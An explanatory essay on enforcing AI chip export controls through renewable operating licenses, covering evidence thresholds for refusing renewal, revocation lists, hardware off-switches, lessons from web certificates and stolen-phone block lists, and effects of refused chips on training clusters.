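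There is a good case for moving the first burden, because the owner can inspect the chip in person and a smuggler can most easily evade a location check by unplugging the network cable. But innocent failures would generate many reports. If faults, repairs or isolated networks kept 0.5% of 100,000 legitimate chips from responding in a given week, there would be 500 failures to sort out. Local laws may also bar some operators from sending data abroad, and the amendment requires the Commerce Department to work out how its rules would apply in countries with such laws.

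The amendment's newer trigger covers only diversion to a destination of concern, while the 2025 bill also covers a chip that has gone to the wrong user. A sale from one Malaysian company to another could therefore require a report under the 2025 bill but not under the amendment.

Neither bill would make a chip stop working. The June amendment states that it does not direct the Commerce Department to require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch." Operating licenses would put more of the burden on the owner than either bill does, because a chip would eventually stop working if its owner did nothing.

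### A threshold based on the cost of each mistake

The issuer can make two mistakes. It can refuse a license to a legitimate chip, at a cost *W*, or it can renew the license of a diverted chip, at a cost *M*. If *p* is the probability that the chip has been diverted, refusing has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*W*, and renewing has an expected cost of *pM*. Refusal is the cheaper choice when

pM > (1 − p)W, which means p > W / (W + M)

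Only the ratio of the two costs matters:

| Cost of a wrongful refusal (W) compared with a missed diversion (M) | Refuse when the probability of diversion is above |
|---|---|
| One-ninth as much | 10% |
| The same | 50% |
| Twice as much | 67% |
| Ten times as much | 91% |

The preponderance standard corresponds to the second row, where both mistakes are equally bad. The last row matches English jurist William Blackstone's maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer.

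Part of *W* is fairly easy to estimate. If a chip rents for $3 an hour, a week's wrongful refusal costs its owner $504 in rent, plus whatever the interruption costs the customers. *M*, the harm done by an unauthorized user with another week of computing, is harder to estimate because it has no market price. Someone who believes that smuggled chips could give China a decisive military advantage will set *M* very high and refuse on thin evidence, while someone who thinks the controls achieve little will set it low and want near-certainty. Their disagreement is about the size of *M*, and the formula can't settle it. For some chips, US policy gives a hint. BIS now considers exports of the H200 to China case by case, which makes it harder to argue that one more H200 there would be a disaster.

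The two costs also change with the length of the refusal. A short, reversible refusal has a lower *W* than a permanent one, so it needs less evidence.

### What a flag means in a fleet of 100,000 chips

Suppose 100,000 chips need operating licenses and 2% of them have been diverted. A test flags 95% of the diverted chips and 1% of the legitimate ones. Because there are 49 legitimate chips for every diverted one, even a 1% error rate produces many false flags. The table also shows the results if the issuer then runs a second test with the same error rates, assuming the errors in the two tests are unrelated.

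| Result | Diverted chips | Legitimate chips | Probability that a chip in this group is diverted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any test | 2,000 | 98,000 | 2% |
| First test flags it | 1,900 | 980 | 66% |
| Both tests flag it | 1,805 | about 10 | 99.5% |
| First test flags it, second clears it | 95 | about 970 | 9% |

If the issuer refused renewal for every chip that failed the first test, about one refusal in three would be wrong. The issuer would be 66% certain that each refusal was right. That is enough if wrongly refusing and wrongly renewing are equally bad, but just short if wrongly refusing is twice as bad, because the threshold is then 67%.

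Refusing renewal only when both tests flag a chip, rather than on the first test alone, reduces wrongful refusals from 980 to about 10. It also increases the number of diverted chips missed from 100 to 195.

These figures all depend on the assumption that 2% of chips are diverted. If the rate were 0.1%, the first test would flag 95 diverted chips and 999 legitimate ones, so the chance that a flagged chip had been diverted would be less than 9%. In the Malaysian data center, where 15% of the chips are missing, that chance would be about 94%. An issuer therefore needs a rough estimate of the diversion rate for the particular country, route or buyer before it can interpret a failed check. It should also expect the test's 95% detection rate to fall as smugglers learn how the test works.

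### When one deception fools both tests

The 99.5% figure holds only if the second test can catch the first one's mistakes. An issuer might rely on an inspector's count and an audit of shipping records. If a smuggler has swapped the serial-number stickers on two servers, the inspector reports the wrong one missing, and the auditor, working from the same numbers, traces the wrong one too. Both tests then flag a legitimate chip and clear the diverted one.

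If the two tests always agree, the second one adds nothing. Both flag the same 1,900 diverted and 980 legitimate chips, and the probability that a flagged chip was diverted stays at 66%. Even a partial overlap in their errors makes the second test much less informative. Suppose a shared cause, such as a corrupted inventory list, produces a tenth of the first test's false flags. The second test then repeats those 98 errors and adds about 9 of its own, so both tests flag 107 legitimate chips instead of the 10 in the table. The probability drops from 99.5% to about 94%. If the shared cause produces half of the false flags, it drops to about 78%.

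The same problem affects chips that pass. Two independent tests would both miss only 5 of the 2,000 diverted chips, but if one trick defeats both, the second test would catch none of the 100 that the first missed. In the Super Micro case, some of the same dummy servers allegedly stood in for real ones at a company audit and again before a government inspection, so treating the two checks as independent would have been misleading.

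An issuer should ask what a smuggler would have to fake to pass each test. A timed reply and an attestation report both rely on the secret key inside the chip, so a smuggler who copies that key can fake both, and the issuer should count them as one piece of evidence. A timed reply and a bank record of the sale have much less in common, so together they are stronger evidence.

### Query, provisional license and refusal

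Since the issuer signs licenses week by week, it does not have to choose at once between doing nothing and stopping the chip. It could match its response to the strength of the evidence:

| Response | What happens to the chip | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Query | It keeps receiving normal licenses while the owner answers questions | A specific fact that needs explaining, such as one failed check |
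| Provisional license | It runs on licenses lasting a few days each | Reasonable cause to believe, from specific facts, that this chip has been diverted |
| Refusal | It stops when its last license runs out | Diversion is more likely than not and above the W/(W + M) threshold, on evidence about this chip that a single deception could not have produced |

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) already does something similar with companies, starting with a limited measure when it can't verify them and moving to a severe one only if the problem continues. *Control Policy End User and End Use Based*, the part of the Export Administration Regulations that contains the Entity List, also contains an Unverified List with milder consequences. BIS uses the Unverified List for foreign companies when it can't complete a check on them for reasons outside the US government's control. In October 2022,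 BIS announced a timetable for cases where a foreign government prevents the check. It would begin adding the company to the Unverified List after 60 days and moving it to the Entity List after another 60.

In the fleet of 100,000, the issuer could put all 2,880 chips that failed the first test on provisional licenses while it ran the second. It would then refuse renewal for about 1,815 and return about 1,065 to normal licenses. Of those it returned, 95 would be diverted chips that the second test missed, and they would keep their licenses at least until the next round of tests.

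Provisional licenses are most useful when a wrongful refusal would do harm faster than a missed diversion would. A cloud company may lose a customer on the first day of an outage, while a smuggler's client who plans to use the chips for years may gain little from three more days of computing. But if the unauthorized user is days away from finishing an important training run (the long computation that produces an AI model), even a short provisional license could be a serious mistake.

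Temporary extensions of a license need a limit. An issuer that keeps granting them has in effect renewed the license without deciding whether it should, and an operator with something to hide will keep asking for more time. The rules could allow 30 days of extensions in total, after which the issuer must either refuse renewal or return to the normal renewal process. The issuer could extend that period if it caused the delay, for instance because it had no inspector available.

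In the Malaysian case, the issuer's treatment of the 300 missing chips would depend on the evidence about each one. If investigators recover 40 of them in the foreign server hall and each signs a challenge with its own key, the issuer can refuse those 40 immediately, because that evidence would be so hard to fake that it is enough on its own. A reliable inventory shows that the other 260 have also left the building, which is reasonable cause for provisional licenses. The operator then has to produce evidence that the issuer can check, such as a repair company's receipt and a signed reply from a chip on the company's workbench. If it can't, the lack of an explanation, the inventory and the recovery of 40 chips from the same racks together make diversion much more likely than not. The issuer would keep renewing the 1,700 chips that the inspector found in place.

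### Evidence that a criminal court has excluded

An issuer may learn of a diversion from a prosecution in which a judge later excludes evidence. According to EconoTimes, a judge excluded key evidence in one of five US prosecutions over Nvidia equipment. The article does not identify the case or give the judge's reason, which is what an issuer most needs to know.

Courts sometimes exclude evidence because investigators broke the rules to get it. Jae Shik Kim, a South Korean businessman, was accused of conspiring to sell aircraft technology to Iran. Judge Amy Berman Jackson suppressed the evidence from his laptop because agents had improperly used a border crossing as an excuse to seize it, according to an AP report on PogoWasRight, a privacy news site. The unlawful search did not make the files less accurate. In the trade-secret case against Linwei Ding, the US District Court for the Northern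 District of California's *Order Granting in Part Motion to Suppress* excluded Ding's statements because officers had violated the *Miranda* rule on warning suspects of their rights. The court let prosecutors keep the evidence from his devices because he had given up the passwords voluntarily. A similar ruling in a chip case might exclude a defendant's confession but allow a spreadsheet of device IDs.

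US law would probably let a government issuer consider unlawfully obtained evidence. Courts exclude such evidence from criminal trials mainly to discourage police misconduct, and the Supreme Court held in *INS v. Lopez-Mendoza* (1984) that this exclusion generally does not apply in civil deportation hearings. BIS's own administrative hearings do not follow courtroom rules of evidence, and the judge can admit any relevant material and decide how much weight it deserves.

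Using illegally obtained evidence to refuse renewal raises a serious objection when the same agency investigates and decides. If BIS agents could search a warehouse illegally, lose the criminal case and still shut down every chip they had found, excluding the evidence from the trial would do little to discourage the next illegal search. A sensible compromise would let the issuer use such evidence to open a query but require separate, lawful evidence before it refused a license. This is often practical because the issuer can challenge the chips again. If a tainted spreadsheet lists a device ID, the issuer can test that chip and see from the new reply whether the suspicion was right. Defense lawyers might still object that the new evidence came from the illegal search.

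Judges also exclude evidence because it is unreliable, such as when nobody can say who had a recovered server between its seizure and its examination, or when a witness is only repeating what someone else said. These weaknesses matter just as much to an issuer, because a lower standard of proof does not make the evidence more reliable.

A prosecution can also collapse for reasons unrelated to where the chips went. In June 2026 Judge Kenneth Hoyt ordered prosecutors in the Houston case to hand over internal White House communications about chip sales to China, and had indicated that he would dismiss the case if they refused. He withdrew the order on 15 June, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge in Nvidia Suit Withdraws Demand for White House Records* (2026).

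The argument behind that dispute could still matter to an issuer. The defense wanted the records because President Trump had announced, hours after the charges, that Nvidia could sell H200s to vetted customers in China. Prosecutors replied that the shipments had no export license when they allegedly took place in 2025. A criminal court has to apply the law as it stood on the date of the shipment. An issuer deciding on next week's operating license also has to ask whether the chip's current user is authorized now, and the answer could differ from the one in 2025.

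## How revocation lists and license expiry stop a chip

When the issuer in the Malaysian case refuses to renew the licenses of the 40 recovered chips, the chips keep running until they use up their current allowance. A direct "off" command would be quicker, but *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), a proposal for programmable security hardware on AI chips, argues that refusing to renew a license is the only reliable remote off switch, because the owner ultimately controls what information reaches the chip and could block the command. Blocking messages to a chip that needs a license also blocks its renewals, so the chip stops sooner.

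Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, compares license expiry to a dead man's switch, like the pedal that stops a train if the driver releases it. No signal can reliably reach a chip that is shielded, disconnected and in an unknown place, so the chip has to stop unless it receives a signal to continue.

License expiry can also stop an honest owner's chips, because a broken network connection or a lost signing key prevents a new license from arriving, just as a refusal does. Petrie therefore suggests licenses that last for days, which leaves time to restore communications or deliver licenses by satellite or on a storage device. The issuer would also need backups of its keys in several places, because losing every copy would permanently disable the chips.

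### The embedded off-switch

Petrie's 2024 design relies on firmware to check licenses. The 2025 design builds the check into the chip's circuits thousands of times over. Each small circuit, or "security block", controls a simple but essential part of the chip's work, such as a switch that sends data left or right. It works as follows:

1. When the chip powers on, every block has an allowance of zero and holds back the part it controls.
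2. Each block generates a nonce, a random number that it uses only once. The chip sends the nonces to the issuer, probably through the owner.
3. The issuer signs a license for each nonce.
4. The block checks the signature against a public key built into its circuit and adds the licensed amount to its allowance.
5. Each operation reduces the allowance by one, and at zero the block stops its part of the chip again.

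A block needs about 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would need 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100.

In the 2024 design, unused license files can travel with a smuggled chip and work when it arrives. In the main version of the 2025 design, the allowance returns to zero when the chip loses power, and a new license has to match a new nonce. A chip unplugged and shipped abroad therefore can't start again until the issuer signs a new license.

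A random nonce doesn't identify the chip it came from, so the issuer would need more information before it could consult a revocation list. Petrie describes a variant that would help: the nonce combines a block's permanent ID with a count of the licenses that block has used. A license for one block then doesn't work in another. Each block would need about 2,000 bits of write-once memory to count five years of daily licenses.

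According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, hardware-enforced licensing still needs research and development. Petrie acknowledges that new hardware takes years to design and longer to replace what is already in use, and that faulty blocks could stop legitimate chips. The chip would also have to send out about 10 kilobytes of nonces, which may worry operators who isolate their data centers to prevent leaks. Petrie mainly considers the threat of a well-funded private group trying to unlock 10,000 or more chips. A government trying to do the same would be harder to stop, and some diverted chips may well end up with state-backed users.

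*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* discusses always letting a chip that has been refused a license perform a basic set of safe actions, much as mobile networks let a blocked phone make emergency calls.

### From a request to a signature

Petrie leaves the question of who should get a license to others. Combining the proposals with the standards of evidence discussed earlier gives a procedure like this:

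1. The owner sends a request containing the device ID and anything else the issuer requires, such as the chip's location and purpose. Al Ramiah and colleagues would allow either a digital check-in or one that people handle.
2. The issuer looks for the device ID in its register of chips. If the ID isn't there, the issuer signs nothing.
3. It checks that the chip has been using its earlier licenses.
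4. It checks the revocation list for the chip and for its shipment, owner and site.
5. If it finds no entry, it signs a normal license. If it finds an entry under review, it signs a provisional license. If the entry calls for refusal, it signs nothing and tells the owner why.

The chip never reads the revocation list, so the issuer doesn't have to distribute it, and an owner can't keep a chip running by ignoring updates.

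Al Ramiah and colleagues give three grounds for refusing to extend a chip's license: the chip has moved to a prohibited country, it has links to a prohibited party, or new export controls now cover it. New controls can affect an owner who has done nothing wrong, so the revocation list should not record a refusal on that ground as diversion.

### What a list entry should contain

The closest working model for a chip revocation list is the block list of phones reported as stolen, lost, faulty or fraudulently obtained, run by the GSMA, the mobile operators' trade association. According to GSMA's *SG.18 Device Registry Specification and Access Policy* (2026), each entry gives the phone's identity number, a reason code and the organization that made the entry. Optional fields hold comments and the name of any third party that requested the entry, such as the police. There is no field for the strength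 of the evidence or for a review date.

An AI chip costs far more than a phone, and the evidence of diversion is often indirect, so its entry should have both. In the Malaysian case, two entries might look like this:

| Field | A chip recovered abroad | A chip still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Device ID | From the chip's own signed reply | From the manufacturer's table of serial numbers |
| Reason | In the hands of an unauthorized user | Missing from its authorized site |
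| Evidence grade | Direct | Indirect, from a reliable inventory |
| Date | Day of recovery and day of decision | Day of inspection and day of decision |
| Scope | This chip only, refuse renewal | This chip only, provisional licenses |
| Review date | In six months | In 30 days |

The evidence grade keeps offices from mistaking a suspicion for a finding as they pass the entry along. Under one of GSMA's reason codes, an operator can list a phone as fraudulently obtained only if it has evidence that supports the allegation on its face and would be enough for a police complaint, whether or not it files one. Because countries define fraud differently, GSMA doesn't expect operators to import these entries from abroad. Countries could also disagree about what counts as diversion.

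### Listing a chip, a shipment, an owner or a site

Each license is for one chip, so the issuer has to translate any broader entry into device IDs.

| What the issuer lists | Chips affected in the Malaysian case | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Chip | The 300 missing chips | The issuer needs every device ID |
| Shipment | All 2,000 | It includes the 1,700 chips still in place |
| Owner | Every chip registered to the operator, at any site | It may miss chips already registered to someone else |
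| Site | Every chip registered at the data center, or every chip known to be in the foreign server hall | Diverted chips have left the first site, and the issuer may not know which chips are at the second |

Adding a shipment to the revocation list works best when the whole consignment disappears before reaching its buyer, because no legitimate user is then running any of the chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a similar case, in which the signal could be switched off for a diverted batch.

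Phone operators can add up to 500 consecutive identity numbers in one record, but GSMA stores each phone separately so that its status can change later. A chip issuer could likewise put a whole shipment on provisional licenses within minutes, then clear chips one at a time as an inspector finds them. Listing an owner is a judgment about a company, much like adding it to the Entity List, so it needs evidence about the company as well as the chips. Broad listings can also seriously harm legitimate users.

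### How long a refused chip keeps running

A refused chip runs until it has used all the cycles it already holds:

time remaining = (cycles left in the current license + cycles in stored licenses) ÷ clock speed

At 1.7 billion cycles a second, one of Petrie's example licenses lasts about 6.8 days.

The table shows what this means for the 300 missing chips, using the earlier rental price of $3 an hour.

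| Full licenses each chip holds | Time until it stops | Chip-hours for 300 chips | Rental value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.8 days | 49,000 | $147,000 |
| 2 | 13.6 days | 98,000 | $294,000 |
| 4 | 27 days | 196,000 | $588,000 |
| 10 | 68 days | 490,000 | $1.5 million |

These times assume that the chip runs continuously. A license has no calendar expiry date, so it doesn't expire while unused. A chip that spends six months in a warehouse with ten unused licenses can still run for 68 days afterwards.

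The delay also starts only when the issuer refuses to renew a license. The missing chips in Malaysia could have been gone for most of the nine months before the inspector arrived, and the issuer would have kept renewing their licenses every week. Discovering the loss three months earlier would save far more time than shortening the license from seven days to one, which saves six days.

Signing shorter licenses would not be hard. If a million chips each needed a license every 6.8 days, the signing service would have to produce fewer than two signatures a second. The embedded design would need about 23,000 a second for the same number of chips, if each chip had 1,000 blocks and each block needed two licenses a day, as in a calculation by Petrie. A large online service could handle that, but legitimate chips would begin to shut down within hours of an outage.

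In the firmware design, memory may limit how short a license can be. If a chip has 100 spare fuses and uses one to record each license, each license must last at least 18 days to cover a five-year life.

### How proof of use limits stockpiling

An owner who expects a refusal has a reason to request licenses early and save them. Petrie suggests that regulators require attestation showing that a chip has used its licenses before they issue more.

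Suppose a chip holds licenses 101 and 102. The issuer signs license 103 only after a signed report shows that the chip has started using 102. The chip then has at most one license in use and one waiting, so it can run for no more than 13.6 days after the issuer refuses to sign another. Without that rule, an owner who had collected ten licenses could run the chip for 68 days.

The rule also helps the issuer detect tampering. If an inspector finds a refused chip that has clearly run for longer than its licenses allowed, either its meter is faulty or someone has interfered with it.

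A stricter limit on reserve licenses leaves legitimate owners with less protection if the issuer goes offline. One reserve license gives them about a week. The issuer could allow more reserve licenses in countries with little diversion and fewer where chips often disappear, although owners there would have reason to complain.

### How websites handle revoked certificates

Websites have a similar problem with certificates, the signed files that let a browser check that it has reached the real site. If someone steals a site's private key, the company that issued the certificate has to withdraw it before it expires, which it can do in two ways.

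A certificate authority can publish a revocation list for browsers to download, or answer queries about individual certificates through the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP). AWS, Amazon's cloud business, describes OCSP as a real-time check that scales better than traditional lists because its responses are smaller. But browsers have usually allowed the connection if no answer arrives. An attacker who can block the answer can therefore keep using a revoked certificate, just as a chip's owner could block an "off" command.

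The web certificate industry is now relying more on expiry. In April 2025 the CA/Browser Forum, which sets the industry's rules, voted to cut the maximum life of a certificate from 398 days to 47 by 2029. Let's Encrypt, a large nonprofit issuer, shut down its OCSP service in August 2025 and has introduced certificates that last about six days. If a key is stolen, the issuer can decline to renew the certificate.

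An operating license most resembles these short-lived certificates, but it is harder to enforce because the holder of a diverted chip wants the check to fail, whereas a browser's user wants to avoid fake sites.

### What Nvidia does with a revoked chip certificate

Nvidia already runs an OCSP service that reports whether an individual chip's certificate is good, revoked or unknown, according to its *API Documentation*. Each supported chip has a certificate for the key it uses in attestation. The sample response in the documentation is valid for one day. According to Nvidia's *Releases*, the service has covered the H100 since July 2023 and NVSwitch, which connects Nvidia chips to one another, since August 2024.

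A revoked certificate makes attestation fail but doesn't halt the chip. Nvidia's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* recommends that the user stop using the device or software and get a replacement. The failed attestation matters to a bank that rents a chip for confidential data and wants proof that the chip is genuine, but a smuggler's customer who never asks for attestation can keep using the chip.

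Some parts of the service would still be useful for operating licenses. Nvidia's *GPU Claims* lists a field for the revocation reason and a separate warning for certificates on hold, a status that resembles a chip under review. Such a service can also make users depend heavily on one company. Intel's method for verifying Nvidia chips locally still needs Nvidia's service for certificate status, and Nvidia announced that users would need an access key from August 2025.

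### What went wrong with lists of stolen phones

Mobile operators have used block lists against phone theft for more than two decades. Every phone has an identity number called an IMEI. When a phone connects, the network can look up its IMEI and refuse service if the number is on the list.

The largest problem with blocking stolen phones is coverage, because each operator chooses whether to block them. GSMA's *Mobile Device Theft* (2025) reports that only 130 of about 800 operators take part in its shared registry. Some of the 130 ignore phones stolen in particular countries. Mobile News' *Fighting Back* reports that some countries run national databases that aren't connected to the shared registry. *Preventing phone theft and robbery* was already calling for governments to promote blocking in 2015.

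London's Metropolitan Police told the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that it had sent Apple and Google the numbers of about 4,000 stolen phones (*Oral evidence*, 2025). It concluded that about 75% of stolen phones go abroad, and that about three-quarters of the exported phones in its sample were back in use. The police now want phone companies to block stolen phones by IMEI, but Apple and Google have raised concerns, according to the BBC's *Apple and Google clash with police and MPs over phone thefts*.

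An operating license would avoid much of this problem because the chip needs one to run on any network. The problem would return if the chip accepted licenses signed by an issuer in another country.

Phone lists also depend on each phone keeping the same identity number. Standards required manufacturers to protect the number, but GSMA says that the technology to do so properly didn't exist at first, and authorized repairers sometimes had to reprogram it. ITU's *Reliability of IMEI* (2020) still described weaknesses that allowed unauthorized changes. When several phones share a number, blocking it also cuts off innocent users, so GSMA's *Device Blocking and Data Sharing Recommended Practice* (2022) tells operators not to block numbers they know to be duplicates.

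Chip manufacturers would have to make sure nobody, including their own repair staff, could change a device ID. If two chips appeared under one ID, the issuer should investigate before refusing either a license, since one may belong to an innocent owner.

A phone's owner can't easily correct a wrong entry. The GSMA says it only hosts the data and takes no responsibility for its accuracy. If an operator thinks another operator has listed its customer's phone by mistake, it can request a review, but the GSMA reserves this for exceptional cases. Normally the operator sends the customer back to whoever sold the phone. A chip issuer would have a weaker excuse for such a policy because it would itself decide which chips to refuse.

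Buyers can also learn of a listing too late. Stolen Phone Checker's *Terms of Use and Disclaimer* warns that a report can take 24 hours or longer to reach the list, and that a phone's status may change after a buyer checks it.

### Who may see the list

Under GSMA's *Mobile Device Crime Data Third Party Access Policy* (2021), anyone can ask whether a phone is listed and get its make and model. Police, customs officers, regulators, repair shops, insurers and used-phone dealers can also see the date of each entry, the reason for it, and who made it. All of them look up one phone at a time. GSMA treats phones' identification numbers like personal data because a phone can often identify its user.

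If a chip issuer published its whole revocation list, it would show which companies were under suspicion and might warn smugglers that investigators had identified a shipment. But a buyer who couldn't check the list could pay millions of dollars for chips that are about to stop working. A reasonable compromise would let anyone with a device ID check whether the chip is clear, under review or refused, and let customs and export authorities also see the reason for that status and the evidence grade.

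A reseller should get the device ID from the chip's signed reply rather than from a sticker, which a seller can replace. The issuer's answer should be dated and signed so that the buyer can later prove it checked. Watching the chip run is a poor test, because a chip that has been refused new licenses would still run for more than two months on ten stored ones.

Even a check that finds no revocation can be out of date by the time the buyer pays. It would be safer to make the sale conditional on the issuer registering the buyer as the new owner and signing a license on that basis. The buyer could withhold payment until that license arrived. The issuer could still refuse a later license because of something the seller had done, so an innocent buyer would need a way to appeal.

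### How an entry comes off the list

The GSMA pairs most reasons for listing a phone with a reason for removing it. An operator can clear a "stolen or lost" entry only by marking the phone as found, and a "fraudulently obtained" entry only by marking it as validly obtained. Only the organization that made an entry can remove it. If several organizations have listed the same phone, it stays on the list until all of them remove their entries.

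Pairing each reason for revoking a chip's license with a reason for restoring it would work well because the issuer would have to record what had changed. "Missing" could pair with "found at authorized site", and "unauthorized user" with "user now authorized". The issuer would also need a code for "listed in error", so that a mistake didn't stay on the chip's record as a past diversion.

Removing a chip from the revocation list takes effect much faster than refusing it a license. Once the issuer clears the entry, it can sign the chip's next license request immediately, and the chip starts again without repair. GSMA gives operators an hour to unblock a phone after a removal, and a chip issuer should be able to match that.

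The review date matters most when nobody acts on it. A legitimate chip could stay disabled for years if its entry remains in force until a busy issuer removes it, but if entries lapse automatically, a diverted chip could start working again because an official missed a deadline. The choice between these rules could depend on the evidence grade. An entry based on a missing chip could lapse unless the issuer renewed it, while one based on a recovered chip could stay in force until the owner showed that something had changed.

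### When issuers disagree

Suppose the United States, Malaysia and the manufacturer are joint issuers. The operator sells some chips to a Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary. The United States calls it diversion, Malaysia considers the sale lawful, and the manufacturer is undecided. Whether the chips stop depends on how many signatures they need. If a license needs *m* signatures from *n* issuers, it takes *n* − *m* + 1 refusals to stop a chip:

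| Signatures needed from three issuers | Refusals needed to stop the chip | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| One | Three | One issuer can keep a diverted chip running |
| Two | Two | Two issuers can overrule the third, rightly or wrongly |
| Three | One | One issuer can stop a lawful chip |

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* mentions a rule under which a license from any one of a set of governments is enough to keep a chip running. This protects owners from a single hostile government, but here Malaysia could keep the chips running even though the United States had refused to license them. Under the two-thirds requirement that Petrie gave as an example in 2024, the decision would fall to the manufacturer, which Petrie thought was too worried about bad publicity to be a good issuer.

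The issuers could share their entries and evidence grades before refusing, which would settle disputes that come from missing information but not disagreements over whether the sale was lawful. They would also have to agree on the signature rule early. In the firmware design, a later update could change whose signatures count, but the embedded design builds the public keys into the circuit, so adding or removing an issuer could mean waiting for new chips.

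## What happens to legitimate chips in the same data center

Refusing to license the 300 missing chips in the Malaysian case does not affect the 1,700 still in the data center, because the two groups are no longer connected. Legitimate users suffer when the issuer refuses a chip that is still in its rack. This may happen because the issuer has the wrong device ID, because it listed a whole shipment or owner, or because the diversion was an unlawful rental and the chip never moved. The damage can spread far beyond the refused chip, since AI chips rarely work alone.

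### How AI chips depend on one another

Many AI servers hold eight chips on one board. The cluster in Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) has 63 such servers, 60 for training a model and three as spares. Newer systems connect all the chips in a rack. Nvidia's GB300 NVL72 has 18 trays with four chips each, and Nvidia's *Network Logical Architecture* describes all 72 chips as working like a single unit.

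A large model doesn't fit on one chip, so many chips share the work. *Nonuniform-Tensor-Parallelism* (Arfeen, Gopireddy and colleagues, 2025) describes how they usually divide it. Within a server or rack, the chips split each layer of the model. Each chip multiplies the data by its own slice of the layer, and the group adds up the partial results. Several groups handle successive layers and together hold one complete copy of the model. Other chips train further copies on different data, and all the copies combine their results after each step. If one chip stops, its group can't complete the sum, the rest of that copy can't continue, and the other copies have to wait.

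Chips that answer users' requests depend less on one another. Each copy of the model can run independently, so when one chip stops, usually only one copy goes down.

### What a stopped chip does to a training job

Chips already fail often enough to show what would happen if some refused to run. The best-known figures, from 2024, are for Meta's Llama 3 training run, which had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on up to 16,384 chips, or about one every three hours. According to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026), hardware failures caused 78% of them.

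Reliability has improved since then, but training jobs have grown. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports that a recurring Meta job on about 32,000 chips had 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers, compared with about 3.8 for Llama 3, assuming eight chips per server. The job spent at least 95% of its time training effectively. But at 100,000 chips, the paper estimates a failure every 18 minutes, each requiring a 10-minute restart, which would leave 44% of the time for training.

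Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a training job that ran on 6,144 GB300 chips for 21.9 days and had to recover 103 times. After each failure, the whole job went back to its last checkpoint, a saved copy of its progress. The median time to the first new training step was 9.7 minutes, but the job took 50 minutes to regain 95% of its normal speed. Reflection AI puts the typical loss at about an hour per failure. At the earlier rental price of $3 per chip per hour, an hour of all 6,144 chips is worth about $18,000, compared with $504 for a week's rental of the one chip that stopped.

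Meta's remedy lets the other copies continue while one recovers. Salpekar and colleagues divide the job into 10 to 20 copies, so a stopped chip temporarily removes 5% to 10% of the computing power. In a test with 98,000 chips, the stall fell from 10 minutes to three, which would raise effective training time from 44% to 80%.

Unlike some hardware faults, a refused license can't be fixed by restarting the chip. Lablup describes software that restarts jobs automatically and treats some errors as temporary, leaving the affected server in use. If the software mistook a missing operating license for a temporary error, it would restart the job on the same server, and the job would stop again. To prevent this, cluster software would have to recognize the chip's license request and stop assigning jobs to that server.

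### If 1% of chips lost their licenses

Suppose the issuer refuses 1% of chips at random. The chance that a group of *n* chips loses at least one is

1 − 0.99^n

This is 7.7% for eight chips and 51.5% for 72. The table applies these figures to a data center with 7,200 chips, 72 of which the issuer refuses.

| How the data center groups its chips | Groups affected if the 72 are random | Groups affected if the 72 are together |
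|---|---|---|
| 900 boards of eight | About 70 | 9 |
| 100 racks of 72 | About 52 | 1 |

In the worst case, one missing chip makes its whole rack unusable for the job, and refusing licenses to 1% of the chips idles more than half the data center. Arfeen and colleagues calculate that when a job splits each layer of a model across 64 chips, training can slow by nearly 10% with 0.1% of chips unavailable.

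Spare hardware prevents much of this. Reflection AI assigns 16 of the 18 trays in each rack to its main job. The other two do less important work and stand by as replacements. If 1% of chips are refused at random, a given tray has a 3.9% chance of losing at least one chip, and a rack has about a 3% chance of losing more than two trays. About 97 of the 100 racks could still supply 16 complete trays, although they would have fewer spares left for ordinary failures.

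Software can help too. Arfeen and colleagues propose letting a group of 64 chips that has lost two continue with 62, on a smaller share of the data. In their simulations, this limits the slowdown to 3% even when many chips have failed. Google instead uses optical switches to remove faulty chips from production immediately, according to *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026). But moving a job to different racks takes a lot of resources, and *Morphlux* (2025) points out that the operator may not have enough unused servers.

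### When refusals would be scattered

Random chip losses are a poor model of smuggling because smugglers sell working servers and have little reason to remove one chip from each of 50 racks. A diversion usually takes whole servers or pallets. The operator loses that hardware and has to rearrange its jobs when the servers leave, so revoking the chips' licenses later changes nothing in the original data center. But it could stop a job in the building where the chips ended up, including work on lawfully bought chips connected to them.

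Scattered refusals are more likely to come from misidentified chips. Repair staff may move trays between racks without updating the inventory. The manufacturer's table may match some serial numbers to the wrong device IDs. If a smuggler copies the IDs of 50 legitimate chips, refusing those IDs also stops the original chips, wherever they are. A data center that buys used parts from several dealers could also receive a few diverted chips in otherwise lawful deliveries.

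If a revocation list would stop single chips in dozens of working racks, the issuer should first suspect an error in its own records. It can challenge those chips at their registered site before their licenses run out.

### The Taiwanese B300 servers

On 24 August 2026, prosecutors in Keelung, Taiwan, announced charges over 130 servers containing Nvidia's B300 chips. Associated Press' *Taiwan charges 9 over illegal AI server exports to China* (2026) reports that the nine accused include one employee of Nvidia and two of Super Micro. Prosecutors allege that a trading company, Flying Tiger Technology, got onto Nvidia's list of approved buyers and ordered servers for a data center that lacked the electricity and bandwidth to run them. Focus Taiwan's *8 indicted over illegal Nvidia server exports to China* (2026) describes three transactions:

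| Transaction | Servers | Allegedly reached China | Seized in Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Second | 64 | 64 | 0 |
| Third | 64 | 8 | 56 |

According to the Associated Press, 50 of the 74 servers went through Indonesia, 16 went directly to China, and eight went through Japan and Hong Kong.

Prosecutors describe the other 56 servers as part of a further diversion attempt that failed. These servers were not running an innocent customer's work when the authorities seized them. The earlier 57% chance that a random server from the order had been diverted no longer matters, because the authorities know which servers they have.

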